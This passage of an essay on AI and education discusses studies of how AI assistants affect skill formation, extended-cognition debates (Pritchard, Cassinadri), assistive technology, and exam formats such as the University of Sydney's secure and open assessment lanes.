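In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied this choice in more detail. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. All of them wrote two short programs, and half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the concepts and could read code and find faults in it.

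The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and was not significantly faster at the programming. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults. Programmers without the assistant typically ran into three errors while working, compared with one for those who had it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without the assistant learned by fixing those errors.

They watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

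| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked one or two questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
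| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and the better programmers may have preferred certain methods. Even so, the lowest scores came from people who went back to the assistant between five and fifteen times and relied on it to find and fix the faults. The two people with the highest average let it write the code and then made sure they understood it. Neither how often people go back to the assistant nor how much they type seems to be a good guide to how much they learn.

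What students can do without a tool also matters for what they know how to do *with* it. Andrada's test for extended know-how seems to require the student to catch some of the tool's important mistakes, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users were weakest at this. If the statistics student can't recognise a faulty analysis without her tool, she is unlikely to recognise one the tool has given her, unless it also helps her find the fault.

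AI can also help people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a mathematics experiment with 274 people. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those who got no help improved by less than 2 per cent. Hints written by human tutors produced smaller gains, but the difference was not significant. It is easy to do better than people who get no help. Bastani's pupils without AI had their books and notes, and Liu's participants who worked alone saw worked solutions, which may be why hints from AI brought no advantage in those studies. Comparing people before and after the help also doesn't show how long they keep what they have learned.

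*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Song Yao, 2026) provides some longer-term evidence. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and linked their records to the entry lists of two international competitions that supervise contestants and ban AI. The patterns are consistent with the competitions admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice. This would explain how two programmers can produce equally good work with AI but differ greatly in skill. However, the data are observational, and findings about elite competitors may not generalize well to students in an introductory statistics course.

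*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly show people performing better with AI, but with flat or reduced ability when they later work without it. It also concludes that these results depend heavily on how people use the tool. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Employers and AI companies can easily observe people using existing skills, but it is much harder to observe whether new people are acquiring them.

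### Do people notice how little they have learned?

A student might use her tool differently if she realised that she wasn't learning. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated their own ability to explain unrelated things more highly. They took this as evidence that people confuse what they can find online with what they have in their heads.

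If the extended mind thesis is true, such confusion might not always be a mistake, because some of what a person can find online could already be part of what she knows. But even then, anyone who overestimates how she did in an examination without the internet is mistaken. Pupils in Bastani's study made this mistake. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot did worse in the examination than pupils who had practised with books, but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't.

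Shen and Tamkin found the opposite. Programmers who had used AI reported learning less than those who hadn't, and some wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. They were experienced programmers, which may have helped them recognise what they had not understood.

People can also misjudge what they learned from a piece of work even when they know who did it. Unlike Calvisius Sabinus, who took his slaves' learning for his own, Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users readily gave the tool credit for much of their code. But a student who knows that her tool wrote the analysis may still mistakenly believe that she learned the method by reading it.

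### What does taking the tool away prove?

Otto couldn't find the museum without his notebook, but neither could Inga if damage to her hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, made her forget the address. Nobody would conclude that the address had never been in her mind. Similarly, a student's failure without her AI tool shows that she depended on it, but not that the tool wasn't part of her mind.

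If a student can't manage without the tool, that doesn't show that the tool was part of her mind either. A diver soon stops thinking clearly without oxygen, but the oxygen tank isn't part of the diver's thinking. Adams and Aizawa accuse extended theorists of making this mistake when they conclude that something is part of a person's mind because the person can't manage without it.

Success without the tool doesn't settle the question either, since a student who can state the rule about paired tests from memory could also have it in her saved note. But her success does show that we don't need the note to explain how she knows the rule.

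The experiments were also poor tests of extended cognition because hardly anyone in them had an AI tool that could plausibly count as part of their mind. Bergh and Vassar switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, and their students used it for half an hour at most. Liu's participants had GPT-5 for about ten minutes, and Bastani's pupils had only four sessions. None of them had kept their notes in the tool for years or come to rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Clark and Chalmers could therefore accept all the results and say that the researchers had taken away an ordinary aid.

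Comparing a person's performance with and without the tool measures how much she depends on it. Tom's fall from 87 marks to 35 is an example. Researchers can measure how the tool affects learning by comparing people who practised with it and people who practised without it, once neither group has it. In Bastani's study, the pupils who had practised with a chatbot scored five points lower in the examination than those who had practised without one. An extended theorist can't explain this gap away by saying that the researchers had removed part of the pupils' minds, because the higher-scoring pupils had no chatbot in the examination either.

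The plain chatbot may have taught pupils something else, such as how to get good answers from a chatbot. Yan and colleagues define learning by what people can do independently, so they would not count an improvement as learning if it disappeared when the tool was taken away. Both groups took Bastani's final examination without the tool. To find out whether pupils had gained an ability they could use only with the tool, researchers would also have to test both groups with it.

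The timing of the test also matters. Liu and colleagues took the assistant away without warning, so they measured people's first reaction to losing it, not what they could do after a little practice. A fairer test would warn people and give both groups the same amount of practice without the tool before comparing them. If the gap closed after an hour, people had lost little of lasting value, but if it remained after several weeks, they had probably missed something important while using the tool.

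Such a test could help distinguish the statistics student who copies from the one who works back and forth with her tool, even if their analyses were equally good. On average, people who ask for explanations seem to retain more than people who ask for answers, but an individual student may be an exception. For example, the student who copies may already have known how to run a paired t-test and wanted to save time.

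We learn least from the experiments about the student who has relied on her tool for years. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a proposed cycle in which delegation weakens students' ability to work alone, which makes them delegate more. The proposal accompanied a survey of 299 science and engineering students, and a survey can't show whether the delegation or the weaker ability came first. If the cycle exists, the student might become less able to do the data analysis alone each year without noticing, because her marks with the tool would stay the same.

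## What examinations should test

If a student can no longer analyse data without her AI tool, the importance of that loss depends on what her education was for. It may hardly matter if the course exists to supply hospitals with correct analyses, but if the course is meant to teach her why an analysis is correct, her instructor needs examinations that would reveal the loss.

### Facts, skills, understanding and character

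Education might teach students facts, such as when to use a paired test, which suits two readings from the same patient, or skills, such as carrying out the test. It might help them understand the test well enough to see what would change if the readings came from different people. Or it might form their *intellectual character*, making them curious, careful and open-minded, so that they check for a patient entered twice even when nobody would notice the mistake.

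Pritchard (2018), in *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, argues that character matters most. He imagines "neuromedia", a technology that works so closely with a person's mind that she often can't tell when she is using it. If she wonders how many moons Saturn has, the answer comes to her as a memory would. If everyone had this, schools would have little reason to teach facts, or even foreign languages. Elsewhere Pritchard describes a child who gets many facts from such a device but never questions them or uses them to find anything out. He expects us to agree that her education is seriously deficient.

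On Pritchard's account, an *intellectual virtue* differs from an ability partly in its motive. A lawyer can reason brilliantly for the prosecution without caring whether the defendant is guilty, whereas an intellectually virtuous person reasons well because she wants the truth. Virtues also guide how we use our abilities. Even if a device gave Dr Watson extraordinary eyesight, he would still lack Sherlock Holmes's sense of what is worth looking at.

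Pritchard also considers a gadget that questions its owner whenever she jumps to a conclusion. With practice, she might use it so fluently that it became part of her thinking. It would then extend her ability to avoid hasty judgements, or her habit of avoiding them. To have the virtue, she would also have to endorse the habit because she cared about the truth. But Pritchard argues that she would then be using the gadget deliberately, for a purpose she had thought about, which would make it an instrument again rather than part of her thinking.

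That last step is doubtful. Andrada argues that people can inspect a device while it remains part of their thinking. Heersmink and Knight describe people who delegate attentiveness to software that blocks social media while they work. They think it is difficult, "but perhaps not impossible", for technology to become part of such traits. Still, a person has to want to concentrate before she turns the software on. A tool can remind a student to check her data, but it is hard to see how it could care about the answer for her.

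*Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, the April 2026 conference paper, applies this argument to AI. It predicts that students will be less inclined to develop their own abilities because AI will often produce better results. It argues that writing, reasoning and discussion are still worth practising because they form a student's character, and that AI can at most help with this. It cites Kosmyna and colleagues' EEG study as evidence that students' abilities may decline, but the trial in a Turkish high school is stronger evidence.

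Pritchard accepts that technology can help form character. In a project he took part in, prisoners used an offline version of an online philosophy course and discussed problems in seminars. Over a couple of months they got better at explaining their reasoning and following other people's, and they stuck with hard problems for longer. They might have improved just as much from the seminars alone.

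Character is hard to mark, however. A student who checks her data only to earn marks does the same thing as one who loves the truth. An examiner can tell whether a student was careful on this occasion, but not why. So Pritchard's view may be a better guide to what to teach than to what to examine.

### Replacing an ability or working with it

Schools have to prepare students for work that involves tools, but students who rely on tools may not develop abilities of their own. *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension* (Cassinadri, 2024) discusses a solution that Pritchard proposed in earlier papers. On his view, if a tool becomes part of a student's thinking, her abilities have grown to include it, so she hasn't simply handed them over to the tool. Pritchard thinks this happens only if she uses the tool actively and critically, so teachers who accept the idea will encourage students to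 use tools that way.

Cassinadri objects that philosophers don't agree on when a tool becomes part of someone's thinking, and that even if they did, teachers might not be able to recognise when it happens. Pritchard himself admits that it may happen rarely, and teachers still have to decide what to do about tools that don't become part of a student's thinking. Extending one ability could also weaken another ability or a virtue. For instance, an app that extended a student's sense of direction might make her less curious about where she was.

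Cassinadri's alternative, adapted from a classification by Marco Fasoli, sorts tools by what they do for the person using them, whether or not they are part of her mind. A driver who could find her own way but passively obeys a satnav is using it as a *substitute* for her own ability. If she combines its directions with her memory of the route, it *complements* that ability. If her sense of direction is so poor that she would be lost without it, its contribution is *constitutive*, which here means only that she couldn't do the task otherwise.

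A tool can play different roles in different parts of a task. In one exercise that Cassinadri recommends, a student asks ChatGPT for several examples of a concept, ranks them, and explains what is wrong with the worst ones. The examples could be studies that need a paired test. The tool invents the examples for her, but she has to use her own understanding to judge them.

Cassinadri leaves teachers to judge, case by case, which abilities a tool may replace. A teacher might ban calculators while children are learning arithmetic, and later be pleased when a physics student has the humility to use one in an examination. We want pilots, however, to keep the ability to fly by hand, because an autopilot can fail. Two studies found that some pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft were poor at it.

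Under Cassinadri's classification, an AI tool is a substitute when a student copies an analysis from it that she could have done herself. If she couldn't have done it, the tool's contribution is constitutive, like that of a printed page to someone reading it. Oddly, two students could therefore do exactly the same thing with the same tool and belong in different classes. An instructor would need a test without the tool to tell them apart, so anyone who wants to use the classification can't give up unaided tests altogether.

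### The internet in Danish examinations

According to Heersmink and Knight, the Danish examinations that let students use the internet but not contact each other began as a trial, and schools later adopted them more widely. Students could already use sources on CD-ROM before the trial.

In Danish language examinations, students might have to combine political speeches, documentaries and film clips, and interpret them using what they already knew about the subject. In mathematics they could look up formulae and check their results on calculation websites. Students needed some knowledge-that to know what to look for, but much of what the examinations tested was know-how, such as using sources to solve a new problem. Heersmink and Knight add *metacognition*, which here includes knowing what tools are available and how far to rely on them.

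This is close to what Wheeler wanted from examinations, but Wheeler was writing before chatbots, when a ban on communication prevented more kinds of help than it would now. A student could find a political speech on a website, but she had to ask another person to interpret it for her. A chatbot can interpret the speech and do the mathematics too, without her communicating with another person. An examiner who kept the old rule and allowed chatbots would no longer be testing the same abilities.

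### Assistive technology

Unaided examinations are hardest to defend for students who depend on assistive technology. For *Extended cognition, assistive technology and education*, Pritchard, English and Ravenscroft (2021) interviewed five teachers at a British school for children with impaired vision. The teachers described Max, a blind boy with some hearing loss, who had to replace the braille device he used for schoolwork, email and Facebook. He lost work on the first replacement and stopped trusting it. With another device, the Brailliant, he learned functions his teacher didn't know. The teacher could also type messages for him to read in braille, and they were soon teasing each other about chess.

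Pritchard and colleagues think that the Brailliant became part of Max's thinking, whereas the first replacement had remained an instrument. They point to his fluency and confidence, and to how he treated difficulties with the device as problems to solve. If they are right, taking the Brailliant away would remove part of his cognitive character, and they find it hard to see what reason there could be to assess him without it. They also suggest, more broadly, that mainstream schools may have a duty to offer technology to students who find a task harder than their classmates do, because whether someone has a cognitive impairment depends on whom we compare her with.

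The evidence that Max's mind extended into his Brailliant is weak. It comes from his teachers' memories of one boy, and an embedded theorist would expect the same improvement from any well-chosen aid. But a school that took the device away before a history examination would be treating him badly whether or not it was part of his mind.

Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, explain why respect for disabled students doesn't depend on extended cognition. They respond to Caroline King and Karina Vold, who make a similar argument about Dana, a student with a learning disability who plans and makes decisions with a graphic organiser, a chart for setting out information. King argues that if the organiser isn't part of Dana's mind, we have to say she is less capable than other students, which marginalises her.

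Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that this follows only if we already think less of people who depend on outside support. Everyone depends on it, and using it well takes skill. Surgeons and pilots use checklists even when they could rely on memory, and we rightly think better of them for it.

Cassinadri and Fasoli add two more students with Dana's disability. Ava leaves all her planning to ChatGPT, and Emma refuses any help and plans badly. If a closely integrated tool is simply part of its user's mind, Dana and Ava deserve equal credit for equally good plans, even though Dana organises and interprets the information herself and Ava doesn't. Cassinadri and Fasoli can give Dana more credit than Ava for the planning, while crediting both students for recognising that they need help.

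An examiner can settle most cases by looking at what the device does. Max's Brailliant would let him read a question about blood pressure and write an answer, but it wouldn't do any of the statistics. Software that reads a text aloud is likewise fair in a history examination, but not in one that tests whether a child can read print. Dana's organiser is a harder case in an examination about planning, because it does some of the planning. One solution is to let every student use an organiser, unless the course is about planning without one.

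In *Artificial intelligence*, Davies extends the argument about assistive technology to AI in universities. Davies thinks an AI system can support learning under three conditions: the person has overall control and takes responsibility for the result; the use is socially positive, which excludes cheating; and the person has learned to use a system designed for people like her. The student who works back and forth with her tool meets these conditions. The student who copies may also meet the first condition, depending on what "control" means, since she could always reject the answer.

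AI also makes it harder to give a student access to a question without helping her answer it, because a program that can read a question aloud can often answer it too. A student who needs questions read to her should have a version that only reads them, at least when the examiner wants to know whether she can answer them herself.

### Matching the format to the ability

No single format gives good evidence of everything an instructor might want to know about the statistics student.

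| Format | Evidence of knowledge-that | Evidence of know-how | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, without AI | Which facts she can recall and apply alone | What she can do alone in the time allowed | Gives little evidence of how well she works with AI |
| Supervised, with AI | Little, unless she has to correct the tool | How well she directs and corrects the tool | Results depend on how good the tool is |
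| Unsupervised, with AI | Very little on its own | That she can get a good result somehow | The tool or another person may have done everything |
| Oral defence | Whether she knows the reasons for her choices | Whether she can adapt the analysis to a new problem | Favours confident speakers |
| Marked process | What she knew at each stage, if the record is honest | How she noticed and corrected mistakes | A tool can write the record |

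In a supervised examination without AI, the instructor could test task (a) by describing several unfamiliar studies and asking which test suits each. If the studies were familiar, a student could memorise "paired t-test" as Ryle's chess player memorised his maxims. For task (b), the instructor could hand out a finished analysis in which one patient appears twice and ask what is wrong with it. This question tests, without AI, the ability to catch mistakes that, on Andrada's account, distinguishes extended know-how from outsourcing.

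If students have AI in the examination, the instructor can put mistakes into the tool. Cassinadri describes a proposal, the "zero trust framework", in which students work with AI systems designed to give them false information, and have to recognise and criticise it. A good tool makes so few mistakes of its own that an examination without planted ones might not show which students would catch them. The method probably overestimates students' ability to catch mistakes, because people who know there is one to find will look harder than they would at work.

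An oral defence suits the question about two patients who missed their second visit. The instructor can change the problem as the student answers, which makes a prepared script much less useful. But explaining an answer is different from knowing it. A nervous student may know that the paired test is right without being able to say why, and Pat could explain ski stunts he had never been able to do. The instructor should also ask the student to do something, such as sketching how the plot would change without the duplicate patient.

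Cassinadri also recommends marking the process as well as the product, as art schools do when students present process diaries. The student would report how she used the tool and justify her choices. An honest report could be strong evidence of know-how, because it would show where she doubted the tool and what she did about it. But a language model can also write a convincing account of doubts the student never had. The instructor can guard against this by asking her in person about a few of the entries.

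Unsupervised work with AI is the weakest evidence of what a particular student knows or can do. It is still worth setting because students can attempt longer and more realistic problems and get criticism as they go. An instructor who sets it for practice doesn't need to find out exactly who did what.

### Secure and open tasks at Sydney

In November 2024, the University of Sydney (2024) announced a policy that separates these purposes. From the first semester of 2025, students could use AI in assessments by default, except in examinations and tests or where teaching staff decided otherwise. From the second semester, the university began to divide all its assessments into two "lanes": *secure* tasks, which staff supervise in person, and *open* tasks, in which students work unsupervised and can use any relevant tools.

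The categories in the University of Sydney's *The Sydney Assessment Framework* reflect each task's purpose. Secure tasks provide assessment *of* learning, which establishes what a student has achieved. Open tasks provide assessment *for* and *as* learning, in which the student learns from feedback and from doing the task.

According to slides from the University of Sydney, staff can allow, restrict or forbid AI in a secure task, but may not restrict or forbid it in an open one. This is sensible, because nobody could reliably enforce a restriction on unsupervised work, and it would mainly disadvantage honest students.

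The original announcement described secure tasks as a way for graduates to show their abilities "without external aids". The University of Sydney's more detailed definition is broader and lets a course coordinator include controlled use of AI in a secure task. This partly answers Jason Lodge's complaint about the two lanes, because Sydney's first lane requires supervision but does not always remove the tool, as it does in CRADLE's description. A secure task can test what a student does alone or what she does with AI, provided the examiner knows which of these is being tested.

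The policy also affects oral defences. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR*, a summary of how AI affects assessment, lists online oral examinations as at risk. A student on a video call could read out answers that an AI tool writes while the instructor speaks, so an oral defence is much better evidence when she is in the room.

According to the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, secure tasks operate mainly at the level of a whole degree programme, and open tasks mainly at the level of a single course. This means staff don't have to secure every task. One possible weakness is that a student could pass introductory statistics largely on open work, and nobody might discover until much later that she couldn't analyse data alone.

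How an instructor combines the marks matters too. Suppose half the mark for a statistics course comes from a secure paper without AI and half from open work with it. Tom, who scored 35 without his tool and 87 with it, would average 61 and pass if the pass mark were 50. If he had to pass the secure paper separately, he would fail. The instructor should require a separate pass if the course promises that its graduates can analyse data alone. Even if it doesn't, an employer would learn much more from a transcript showing 35 and 87 than from one showing 61.
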